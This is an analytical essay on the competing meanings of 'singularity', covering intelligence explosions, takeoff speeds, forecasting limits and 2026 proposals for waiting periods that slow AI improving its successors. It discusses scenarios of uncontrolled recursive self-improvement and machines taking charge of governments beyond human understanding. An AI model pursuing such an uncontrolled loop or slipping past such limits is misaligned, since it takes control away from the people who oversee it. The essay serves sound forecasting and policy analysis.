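Assuming the original proof ran to 250,000 pages, Jay estimates that the compact version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. But Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called the 250,000 figure a joke and put the real length at about 60,000 pages. With that length, the same calculation gives about 310 pages, though compact code may need more explanation per line. Alpöge also admitted that he had made the proof long partly for fun and that most of it was probably unnecessary. Its length is therefore poor evidence that an AI's reasoning is too deep for people to follow.

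Readers can already follow the outline in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which divides the argument into 14 components and describes it in three stages. The first uses number theory to establish a limit on certain sums over primes. The second uses analysis and this limit to rule out zeros of the zeta function on one side of the centre line, and the third uses a symmetry of the function to rule them out on the other.

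De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, so one that nobody understands has missed the point. Their objection concerns the purpose of mathematics and does not affect whether the theorem is true. Cohn (2026) makes an argument that does bear on foresight in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, where he writes that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. If mathematicians collected answers faster than they could understand them, they could be certain of every theorem and still get worse at judging which questions to ask next.

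## How the loose versions fit together and the extreme versions conflict

Altman mixed the vocabulary of all three claims in one essay in 2025, 27 years after people began trying to separate them. Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg each listed meanings of the word "singularity". Yudkowsky added that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. He gave no argument that the core claims support one another and argued for only two of the three contradictions, so most of his thesis still needs testing.

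### Three attempts to sort the meanings

Bostrom wrote his list for the discussion of Vinge's ideas that Hanson organised in 1998. As reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), it has three entries:

- *verticality*, a time when technology develops extremely fast
- *superintelligence*, the creation of superhuman AI
- *unpredictability*, a point beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics

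Bostrom asked whether, if verticality and superintelligence came true but unpredictability did not, people should say that there had been no singularity or that there had been one whose nature Vinge got wrong. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not talk past each other. Vinge partly answered it by describing verticality as "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, so speed was not part of his definition.

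In the same discussion, the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick passed on a different list of three, by Sandberg. It consisted of a *transcension*, in which people turn into something more than human; an *inflexion point*, where progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down; and a *wall*, the date after which things get too weird to predict. Only the wall matches an entry on Bostrom's list.

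Yudkowsky wanted arguments rather than events, so he required a school of thought to have an "internal structure of argument, not just a definition". He dismissed the inflexion point because nothing interesting follows from it. His list is therefore less like Bostrom's than it looks. Bostrom's "superintelligence" is something that might come to exist, while the intelligence explosion on Yudkowsky's list is one way it might come about.

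Yudkowsky also named a fourth meaning, *apocalyptism*, held by people who have heard only that some nerds expect something huge and who dismiss the whole subject as "geek religion". This is an opinion about the believers, not about minds or machines. It is partly right about their motives, but those motives don't make their claims false. Vinge, for example, suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that fitted "some kind of inner needs".

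In 2010 Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings.

| Meaning | Bostrom, 1998 | Yudkowsky, 2007 | Sandberg, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology changes faster and faster | Verticality, but only at extreme speed | Accelerating change | Accelerating change |
| Better technology helps people make better technology | Absent | Part of accelerating change | Self-improving technology |
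| Minds improve minds in a loop | Absent | Intelligence explosion | Intelligence explosion |
| Superhuman minds come into being | Superintelligence | Only as part of other claims | Emergence of superintelligence |
| People cannot foresee what follows | Unpredictability | Event horizon | Prediction horizon |
| Life or society takes a new form | Absent | Part of event horizon | Phase transition |
| Growing complexity ends in a crisis | Absent | Absent | Complexity disaster |
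| Change peaks and begins to slow | Absent | Considered and rejected | Inflexion point |
| Progress becomes infinite | Absent | Absent | Infinite progress |
| Nerds have invented a religion | Absent | Apocalyptism | Absent |

In Sandberg's list, a phase transition is a change to a new form of organisation, as when single cells began to live together as larger organisms. One example of a complexity disaster comes from research showing that wealth and invention in cities grow faster than population. In a model based on this research, a growing city runs short of resources and collapses unless an innovation relieves the shortage, and each innovation must come sooner than the last. Sandberg doubted that many people believed in infinite progress.

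All three lists include a limit on foresight, and they roughly agree about speed. They differ most over intelligence, where Bostrom names a result, Yudkowsky names a cause and Sandberg lists both. Sandberg had a good reason to separate them, which he illustrated with a model he calls a *linear takeover*. Suppose that machine ability rises by one point a year from zero, and that every human scores between 50 and 55. The machines rank below every human for fifty years, then overtake everybody within five. This would feel like an explosion, even though progress never sped up and no machine helped to design another.

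What Sandberg's list lacks is Yudkowsky's division of each claim into a modest version and an extreme one.

### How the core claims support one another

Faster progress should bring superhuman machines sooner, as Vinge assumed in his 1993 paper. But acceleration supports only half of the intelligence explosion claim. It is a reason to expect a machine that designs minds better than people do, but not to expect that its designs would start a loop of further improvement. Sandberg adds that historical growth figures can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Such figures can only reveal a process that is already under way.

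The link in the other direction is stronger. Yudkowsky argues that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so better minds should produce better technology faster. Even ordinary minds might be enough if people could copy them. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, concluded that extremely rapid growth is likely once minds become fairly cheap to copy. He also described a model by Hanson in which machines take over human work. The economy then grows at least ten times as fast as now and doubles within months, partly because factories can produce machine workers to meet demand, whereas people have to grow up first. In that model, technology doesn't improve any faster as the economy speeds up, and no machine is smarter than a person.

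Vinge thought that acceleration could not last without superintelligence, because tools and designs would become too complex for people to handle and progress as a whole would then level off.

Unfamiliar minds should also make the future stranger, and an intelligence explosion adds to this because people design only the first machines. The link is weak if the loop produces only faster or more numerous copies of minds like ours. Speed can make the future stranger without any new minds, since a ten-year forecast has to cover more change when change is faster. Sandberg's definition of a prediction horizon allows either rapid change or superhuman intelligence as the cause, while Yudkowsky's event horizon allows only superhuman intelligence.

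None of this makes strangeness a cause of anything, and a world can be bewildering without being fast. It is still right to say that the loose versions "support each other", because if one claim is evidence for another, the second is also evidence for the first, whatever causes what. Suppose somebody puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 30 percent, the chance of a future stranger than most science fiction at 50 percent, and the chance of both at 27 percent. If she learned that the explosion would happen, her estimate for the strange future should rise from 50 to 90 percent. If she learned instead that the future would be strange, her estimate for the explosion should rise from 30 to 54 percent. Both estimates rise by a factor of 1.8, and the two factors would be equal whatever numbers she started with.

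Her estimate for the two together is still only 27 percent, lower than for either alone. The same goes for definitions that combine several claims. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defines the word by four elements: a radical break in human history, a trigger in the form of AI comprehensively more intelligent than people, a transition that lasts at most about a decade, and outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. If each element had an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, all four together would have a 41 percent chance.

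### Dated curves against a runaway

As an example of a contradiction, Yudkowsky describes someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. Once minds that run at the speed of transistors take over the research, progress should speed up, and the old curve will give dates that are much too late. Suppose such minds arrive at the start of 2035 and make progress ten times as fast. The progress that the curve predicts for the 64 years to 2099 would then be complete by the middle of 2041.

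The contradiction is strict, because progress can't both keep to its old pace and leave it. But it arises only if someone forecasts progress after the self-improvement loop has started, using a curve that leaves out the loop's effect. A person can consistently use a curve to predict when the first superhuman AI will arrive and expect runaway progress afterwards, as Vinge did.

The loop may start gradually, though. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft*, a set of answers about AI posted online for criticism, objected that computers have helped people design computers for decades. The commenter wrote that machines take over the work by degrees, which gives a different growth curve from one in which computers reach the human level and then suddenly take off. In that case, the old curve would start to be inaccurate before any machine was superhuman.

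A smooth formula can also include the loop, describing a runaway and even giving it a date, as the hyperbolic curves do. Kurzweil's own equations come close to this. In them, spending on computers grows at a fixed percentage rate, regardless of how knowledge grows. Sandberg saw no reason why growing knowledge shouldn't raise spending too, and noted that if it did, the curve would reach infinity at a finite date.

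Two growth laws that the roboticist Hans Moravec explored, and that Sandberg reports, show how small the difference can be. X stands for knowledge and starts at 1, and log is the natural logarithm:

dX/dt = (1 + log X)X

dX/dt = (1 + (log X)²)X

The first has the solution X = exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential that stays finite at every date. The second has the solution X = exp(tan t), which becomes infinite when t reaches about 1.57.

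| Time t | X under the first law | X under the second law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 | 33 | 1.3 million |
| 1.6 | 52 | already past infinity |

At t = 1, the curve that will explode is still slightly below the other. Someone who had measured knowledge until then, with the usual errors, could not tell whether the curve she was on was about to explode or would keep giving sensible dates for a long time. The strong claims of accelerating change and intelligence explosion may therefore fit almost the same past, even though they contradict each other about what happens next.

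Extrapolation can also fail without any runaway. Sandberg describes a study in which Hanson fitted the history of the world economy with three periods of exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 909 years while they farmed, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Growth was roughly steady within each period, and the transitions between periods were quick. On this account, the core claim of accelerating change holds for history as a whole, but the strong claim fails because extrapolating the steady growth within a period would not predict the next jump. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days. Hanson tried to date it by assuming that every period lasts for about the same number of doublings, but he could only place it somewhere in the twenty-first century.

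### Dated curves against unpredictability

The strong versions of the event horizon and accelerating change claims conflict most directly, because both are about what people can know. The strong event horizon claim rules out any forecast, however vague, for the world after superhuman minds exist. It therefore contradicts Kurzweil's forecast that intelligence will have grown a billionfold by 2045. It is compatible with his date of 2029 for AI that matches people in everything, since nothing superhuman has to exist before then.

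Bostrom's version of unpredictability allows a little prediction, because he exempts what follows directly from physics. A forecaster could work out the physical limits of computing, but not when computing will reach them.

The core versions of the two claims are compatible. Someone might expect the price of computing to keep falling at a fairly predictable rate and also expect superhuman minds to find very strange uses for computing.

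Limits on foresight that don't come from superhuman minds are usually a matter of degree. Sandberg describes Hamacher's economic model, in which supply and demand set prices and quantities one step at a time. For some settings, small errors in the starting figures grow exponentially, so forecasts eventually become worthless even though nobody in the model is superhuman. If the errors doubled every year, starting figures ten times as accurate would keep forecasts useful for only about 3.3 years longer. Precise dates can't be predicted beyond a certain point, but short forecasts still work, and long-run averages may too. Under the strong event horizon claim, neither would work once superhuman minds exist.

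### A runaway against unpredictability

Yudkowsky gives no argument that the strong versions of the event horizon and the intelligence explosion conflict, but one is easy to supply. The strong intelligence explosion is a prediction that superhuman minds will go on improving minds until they reach superintelligence. If nobody can predict anything about superhuman minds, nobody can predict that either. For all anyone could know, they might decide to stop. Chalmers thought such a decision, by them or by people, was the most likely obstacle.

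The two claims could both be true, since a runaway could happen in a world where nobody had any means of foreseeing it. But nobody could have good grounds for believing both, because any reason to expect the runaway would also be a reason to predict something about superhuman minds. Similarly, the sentence "It is raining, and nobody has any evidence that it is" may be true, but nobody could have evidence that it is true.

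Even this difficulty goes away if the limit on foresight applies only to what superhuman minds would plan and invent, not to how capable they become. A runaway would then make the limit more severe, since each generation of minds would be further from anything people know.

| Pair of strong claims | Before superhuman minds exist | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dated curves and runaway | No conflict, unless the loop starts early | Strict contradiction, if the curve leaves out the loop |
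| Dated curves and unpredictability | No conflict | Strict contradiction |
| Runaway and unpredictability | No conflict | Both may be true, but nobody could have grounds for both |

Yudkowsky was right to write only that the strong claims "tend to" contradict one another. Nearly all the conflicts concern the time after superhuman minds arrive, so a person can avoid some of them by applying the claims to successive periods, as Vinge did in 1993.

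### One world for each claim

Yudkowsky calls the three claims "logically distinct". If they are, then for each claim we should be able to imagine a world, however unlikely, in which it is true and the other two are false.

Accelerating change could happen on its own if materials, energy and medicine improved faster every decade, because each advance gave engineers better tools, while software lagged behind. Vinge suggested a rule that would cause this lag and called it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this rule, the most that software can achieve rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware became a thousand times more powerful every decade, software would improve by the same fixed amount each decade. No program would ever get as good as people at designing programs, so there would be no loop of programs designing better programs and no superhuman minds to make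 the future strange. Vinge didn't claim that the rule was true, and he expected progress to slow down in such a world. In his slides for a 2005 talk, he imagined its inhabitants practising archaeology on software thousands of years old.

In 1998, Bostrom had considered a similar case, in which people had nanotechnology that could build almost anything from individual molecules, but no superintelligence. He expected progress to be very fast by today's standards. Yet he didn't think there would be a singularity, because people would still have to design all the complicated things the technology could make.

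An intelligence explosion without accelerating change or an event horizon is harder to picture. Suppose that technology has always advanced at a steady pace. A laboratory builds an AI that is slightly better than its makers at designing AI, this AI designs a better one, and so on. The loop reinforces itself, but discoveries get harder so quickly that each round takes longer than the last. Outside the laboratory, factories and clinical trials still limit how fast technology advances. The AIs have aims that people chose and checked, and they run much the same hospitals and farms as before. This satisfies the core claim of an intelligence explosion, but change does not accelerate and life does not become especially strange.

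Sandberg's linear takeover illustrates the event horizon without the other two. Human engineers improve AI at a constant pace until it surpasses every person. A treaty then keeps the machines out of AI research, so they never improve one another, and technology in general advances no faster than before. But the machines take charge of governments and markets and run them for reasons no human can follow, and within a generation life is weirder than most science fiction.

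### Whether unpredictability is Vinge's claim

Yudkowsky identifies the event horizon as the original meaning of the word and names Vinge as its advocate. That description fits Vinge's 1983 column, which contains little else, but it fits his later work less well because he came to treat superhuman intelligence as the essential part. Hanson even thought the radical part of Vinge's view was its timing.

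In September 1998 Vinge explained why he preferred the word "singularity" to "horizon". "Horizon" reminded him of earlier technological horizons, which people had coped with because human minds are flexible. He expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human being. "Horizon" also suggested to him that the same traveller continues to exist as she moves forward, which he doubted. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child, which could be called mere enhancement of the embryo, but the change is so large that the description seems wrong.

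So Vinge rejected the word "horizon" in "event horizon", the label Yudkowsky later gave his view, because he found it too mild. He seems to have meant the ordinary horizon, which recedes as a person walks towards it, rather than the edge of a black hole. He conceded that people who themselves became greater than human would be right to call the change a horizon.

*FAI FAQ draft* put the phrase "event horizon" in quotation marks and attributed it to Vinge's 1993 paper. A commenter replied that the paper mentions neither event horizons nor black holes, and asked whether Vinge had made the comparison somewhere else. He had made one in his 1983 column, but with the centre of a black hole rather than its event horizon.

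The core claim about the event horizon is therefore Vinge's, as part of a larger view. He held the strong claim as an intuition and offered some points in its favour, but he had no decisive argument for it. Yudkowsky, who did not share the position, supplied his own argument for it, that you would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move.

### Whether these are schools

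Yudkowsky's original list of the three schools named several advocates of accelerating change, including the futurist Alvin Toffler with a question mark after his name. The reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, gives a neater division, with Kurzweil for accelerating change, Vinge for the event horizon and Good for the intelligence explosion. That division, like the word "school", suggests that each author belongs to only one group.

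The authors are hard to assign to a single meaning. Sandberg lists Vinge as a proponent of the prediction horizon, but later in the same paper he quotes a passage by Vinge and calls it a restatement of Good's model. Vinge's 2005 slides go from hardware trends to minds that surpass ours, and then to a less knowable world. They also include Kurzweil's 2005 book among examples of a soft takeoff, so Vinge evidently thought Kurzweil was describing a slower version of the same event rather than a rival idea. Another commenter on *FAI FAQ draft* called many versions of the idea hybrids, and pointed out that AI is a major part of Kurzweil's picture and that he also discusses the difficulty of prediction.

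If Yudkowsky is right that the core claims support one another, anybody with good reasons to believe one has some reason to accept the rest, so we should expect many thoughtful people to believe all three. The word "school" would suit the strong claims better, because people sometimes have to choose between them.

Yudkowsky complained that people mash the three ideas into "Singularity paste". An author can hold several of them at once, but strong versions can conflict, so it is a mistake to combine those without checking whether they fit. Transpolitica's definition limits the change to about a decade, which is a prediction about what happens after superhuman AI has triggered it, yet it also describes the outcomes as "practically impossible to foresee". Without the word "practically", the definition would contradict itself.

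## How one meaning is mistaken for another, and what depends on telling them apart

AI researchers also conflate these claims. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere. The researchers used "singularity", "takeoff", "intelligence explosion" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way. One, who worked at a leading AI company, defended the word "singularity" by saying "I view it as an event horizon", because it was impossible to see what it would be like to have built something "that's self-improving so quickly". That remark combines a limit on foresight, a feedback loop and rapid improvement.

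### One word and one founding text

Vinge's 1993 paper, which later writers usually cite as the source of the idea, makes all three claims within a few paragraphs. Readers can correctly attribute any one of them to Vinge, so two people can agree that "the Singularity" is likely, cite the same paper and expect different things. Someone who expects technology to keep speeding up will see a fall in chip prices as strong evidence, while someone who expects machines to design their successors will see it as nearly irrelevant.

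Even a written definition can leave the meanings confused. Field and colleagues defined "intelligence explosion" for their interviewees as a process in which each AI builds a better successor more quickly than its own makers built it, so that capabilities grow exponentially. But METR had already found exponential growth in time horizons while people still did most of the research. Someone who expected that trend simply to continue, with AI doing the research, would expect the exponential growth in the definition but might not expect each AI to build its successor more quickly than it was built itself.

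### The centre and the edge of a black hole

*FAI FAQ draft* explained the event horizon claim by comparing it to a black hole, implying that physics stops working at the horizon. A commenter corrected this, noting that physics fails only at or near the centre.

Physicists once had similar trouble telling two kinds of singularity apart. Ord recalls that Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the horizon. Physicists needed decades to establish that this was an artefact of his coordinates. Changing the coordinates removes it, but not the infinity at the centre.

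Ord thinks that some measures of AI could mislead people in the same way. A program that fails at one task in 100 completes about 100 tasks per failure. If it improves to one failure in 1,000, that number rises to about 1,000, and if it stops failing altogether, the number becomes infinite. A graph of tasks per failure would shoot up to infinity, while a graph of the same program's success rate would rise only from 99 percent to 99.9 and then to 100. METR's time horizon behaves rather like tasks per failure. An AI system that never failed at METR's kind of task would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be uncreative or unable to learn from experience. This could happen without an intelligence explosion, and the result would not be hard to foresee.

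The mixed metaphor also encourages people to conclude, wrongly, that if a formula gives infinity on a certain date, nobody can know what happens afterwards. The infinity shows only that they need a different formula. The doomsday equation gives no sensible population for December 2026, but demographers can estimate the number of people alive then.

### Curves that start alike

Suppose AI software doubles in quality in 12 months. In the simple model of returns, it will be 8 times as good after three years if r = 1 and about 9.3 times as good if r = 1.1, although only the second curve reaches infinity in a finite time.

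That is a gap of 16 percent, and measurements of AI ability, such as METR's time horizons, are much rougher than that. So for years the same data can fit both steady growth and a runaway, and people who expect either one may think the data support them.

Ord shows that whether growth reaches infinity depends on returns along the whole path, because strong returns later can make up for weak ones now. Even accurate measurements over a few years therefore can't confirm that an explosion is under way or rule one out. Ord would still treat returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also consider whether returns are rising or falling, and how much shorter each round of improvement can get.

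### Defending one claim and using another

In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named a pattern of argument after the motte-and-bailey castle. Medieval lords preferred to live in the courtyard, or bailey, but retreated to a cramped tower on a mound, the motte, when attacked. People can likewise defend a modest version of a bold claim when someone challenges it, then return to the bold version when the critic has left.

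Vinge habitually gave critics the mild version of his claim and interviewers the strong one, which fits the pattern, though there is no sign that he meant to mislead anybody. Only the strong version implies that forecasting is pointless, and he had successfully defended only the mild one.

"Recursive self-improvement" is open to the same confusion. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complaining that people treat it as all or nothing. The term covers what AI companies have done for years, such as using their models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code for filtering data. At the other extreme, it covers an AI that builds its successor, which builds the next one, without people taking part or understanding the process. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and says that AI can't do it yet.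 Pointing to a data-filtering script shows that some recursive self-improvement exists, but not how fast the full version would go.

### Refuting Kurzweil and dismissing Good

Critics also mistake one meaning for another. In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that there was not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity. He listed inventions that futurists had promised in his childhood, such as domed cities and commuting by jet pack, and added that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust". This is a fair answer to anyone who predicts the date of thinking machines from a graph of calculations per dollar.

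A missed date doesn't refute Good's argument. Good asked what would happen if people built a machine that was better than they were at designing machines. He also guessed, wrongly, that they would probably build one within the twentieth century, but his argument about what would follow doesn't depend on when they build it.

Allen and Greaves, the critics who proposed a "complexity brake", attributed the idea of a singularity to Vinge and Kurzweil together and then mostly criticized Kurzweil's law. Their brake is also relevant to Good's argument, because if each advance in understanding minds is much harder than the last, r may fall below 1. But they described a brake on human scientists, and they would have needed a further argument to show that it would slow machine researchers just as much.

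The word "singularity" misleads some critics. Sandberg observed that many people assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so dismiss the whole subject as physically impossible. Their objection is a good reason to reject infinite progress, but hardly anybody believes in that.

### The change of vocabulary

The research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 to work on self-improving AI was for many years called the Singularity Institute. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to its announcement, Singularity University had taken over the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, the previous December, and the institute had agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations.

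Officially, the clash was between brands rather than meanings, but the brands stood for different claims. Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, taught executives and entrepreneurs about rapidly improving technologies, while the institute worried about an intelligence explosion that people could not control. Someone who mistook one organization for the other would also have confused their claims.

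Bostrom gave the intellectual reason for dropping the term "singularity" in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he wrote that it had been "used confusedly in many disparate senses" and had picked up an aura of techno-utopianism. He stopped using it and wrote about an intelligence explosion, the idea he cared about. Many researchers did the same. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, says that people who work on AI alignment no longer use the word much, though company chiefs have since revived it.

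"Takeoff", one of the replacements, has the advantage of letting people discuss how fast superintelligence arrives without assuming a cause. AISafety.info points out that a hard takeoff need not involve recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvements by human researchers may produce large enough jumps for a hard takeoff before any such loop begins. Conversely, recursive self-improvement could begin gradually.

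Writers define "slow takeoff" differently. Bostrom used the term for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined it as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy now takes more than twenty years to double, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would include the fastest growth in history, and he expected it to end in hyperbolic growth. A reader who knew only the word "slow" might be wrongly reassured.

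The term "transformative AI" avoids the problem because it is defined by effects. Holden Karnofsky popularised it in 2016 at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Using it doesn't require accepting any of the three claims, so people who disagree about all of them can still plan for the same event. But the threshold is vague, and the term doesn't indicate whether progress will keep accelerating after AI has crossed it.

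Even "intelligence explosion" is now used more loosely. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. A single large jump in speed could meet that definition, as in the work of Davidson and colleagues. The newer terms are an improvement mainly because writers tend to define them, but the interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that people don't keep to those definitions in conversation.

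### What AI researchers say when asked separately

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Separate questions about acceleration and an intelligence explosion got quite different answers. In the table, "human-level AI" means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

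| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When was progress in your area faster? | 60% said the second half of their time in it, 17% the first half |
| Is the argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct? | Median answer: "even chance" |
| Will global technological progress be dramatically faster after human-level AI? | Median chance: 20% within 2 years, 80% within 30 |
| Will AI be vastly better than people in every profession after human-level AI? | Median chance: 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |

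The argument in the second row was that once AI does nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median researcher did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave it a substantial chance. Most researchers in the same population thought progress had already sped up, although people may remember recent advances better.

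Nobody who accepted the strong event horizon claim could have answered the last two questions, because they are about the world after superhuman machines. The survey also predates most of the work AI now does in AI research, so opinions may have changed a good deal.

The 2025 interviews drew different responses to the core and strong versions of the same claim. Only two of the 25 researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth, mostly because of limits on computing power, data or AI's ability to come up with good ideas. Field and colleagues would have missed this difference if they had asked only whether people "believed in the intelligence explosion".

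Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies. Interviewees explained this by saying that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, that the companies have investors to impress, and that academics who raise the subject risk looking like cranks. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so the counts are better evidence that such combinations of views exist than of how common they are.

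METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute separated the steps more cleanly in a pilot survey. They asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters" to suppose that AI had matched top human researchers by 2027, and then to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast. Respondents could answer without predicting when AI would reach that level.

### What would count against each claim

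| Claim | Evidence against it | What it means for forecasting | Policy that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Doubling times that stay constant or lengthen on many measures | Extend trends, but expect doubling times to shrink | Slow development generally, or help institutions adapt faster |
| Intelligence explosion | Equal gains that take longer and longer after AI does all the research | Trends are useful until AI takes over the research, and then returns and the length of each round matter more | Limit how new models help build their successors |
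| Event horizon | Repeated success in foreseeing what superhuman systems bring about | Give wide ranges for outcomes and don't try to name the means | Check what AI systems want, and limit how far they surpass people |

The strong version of the event horizon claim would leave the last two columns of its row empty. As Bostrom pointed out, people who can't foresee anything have no reason to choose one policy over another.

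Most of the evidence about the intelligence explosion is inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work that Anthropic's AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This shows how far AI has taken over the loop, but a fully automated loop could still slow down. Judging whether it would requires an estimate of the returns to research, r. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI. If r stayed at those levels after full automation, and no bottleneck intervened, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A measurement over a few years can't establish whether r would stay there.

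Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Ord would add how long each round of improvement takes, especially for the main stage of training and for later training on problems whose answers a computer can check. These figures would not help much in testing whether technology in general is accelerating.

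### Amodei's waiting period

Three proposals from the autumn of 2026 address different claims. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked companies to improve AI models more slowly, so that work on reducing risks could keep up. This proposal addresses the speed of progress, whatever its cause.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It calls for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. Pacing the frontier is again about speed in general, while the speed limit is about feedback. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future ones, and a qualified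 agency could make the wait much longer.

Sam Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo the same day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and warned that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Their worry is close to the core claim about the event horizon. A waiting period would not remove it, because a three-month delay would not make a model that nobody understands any easier to understand.

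The waiting period sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. With a 90-day wait, the loop could run at most four times a year even if training took no time, and about twice if training took three months. Growth could then never reach infinity on a particular date, however good each new model was. But the wait does not limit how much each model improves on the last. If every model were ten times as capable as the one before, four rounds would still multiply capability by 10,000. The wait also does not stop people or older models from continuing the research.

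Lifland's estimates show why it matters whether a policy acts on the loop. Anthropic recently delayed the main stage of training for its next model by six weeks. In the AI Futures Project's model, such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. If developers kept this up throughout a takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 14-day wait has several times the effect of the six-week delay because it applies again in every round. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that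 the rule covers every small improvement. The group's model did not predict this autumn's acceleration, so these comparisons deserve more trust than the exact delays.

Lifland likes the idea but considers the period too short. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause in AI research and then an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises the 14 days more harshly. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85. If it takes six more generations of models to reach the capabilities he fears, the waits would add up to only twelve weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in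 *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws, but considers Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate.

Any such rule also has to define which models are "significantly" more capable. One forecaster told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a threshold is, the less it relates to the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion. A company could release many small improvements that each stayed below the threshold, and the loop would continue almost as before.

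David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects from the opposite side. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules that suit them and hurt their competitors. He argues that big laboratories with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but businesses that build many small custom models can't. This is a serious objection to compulsory assessments and audits if they apply to small models, but a much weaker one to the waiting period, which would mostly hold back whichever company was ahead and would not affect a business adapting a small model. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, because people can download and customise them, leaving few guardrails. That worry is about misuse, though, and would remain even if all three claims were false.
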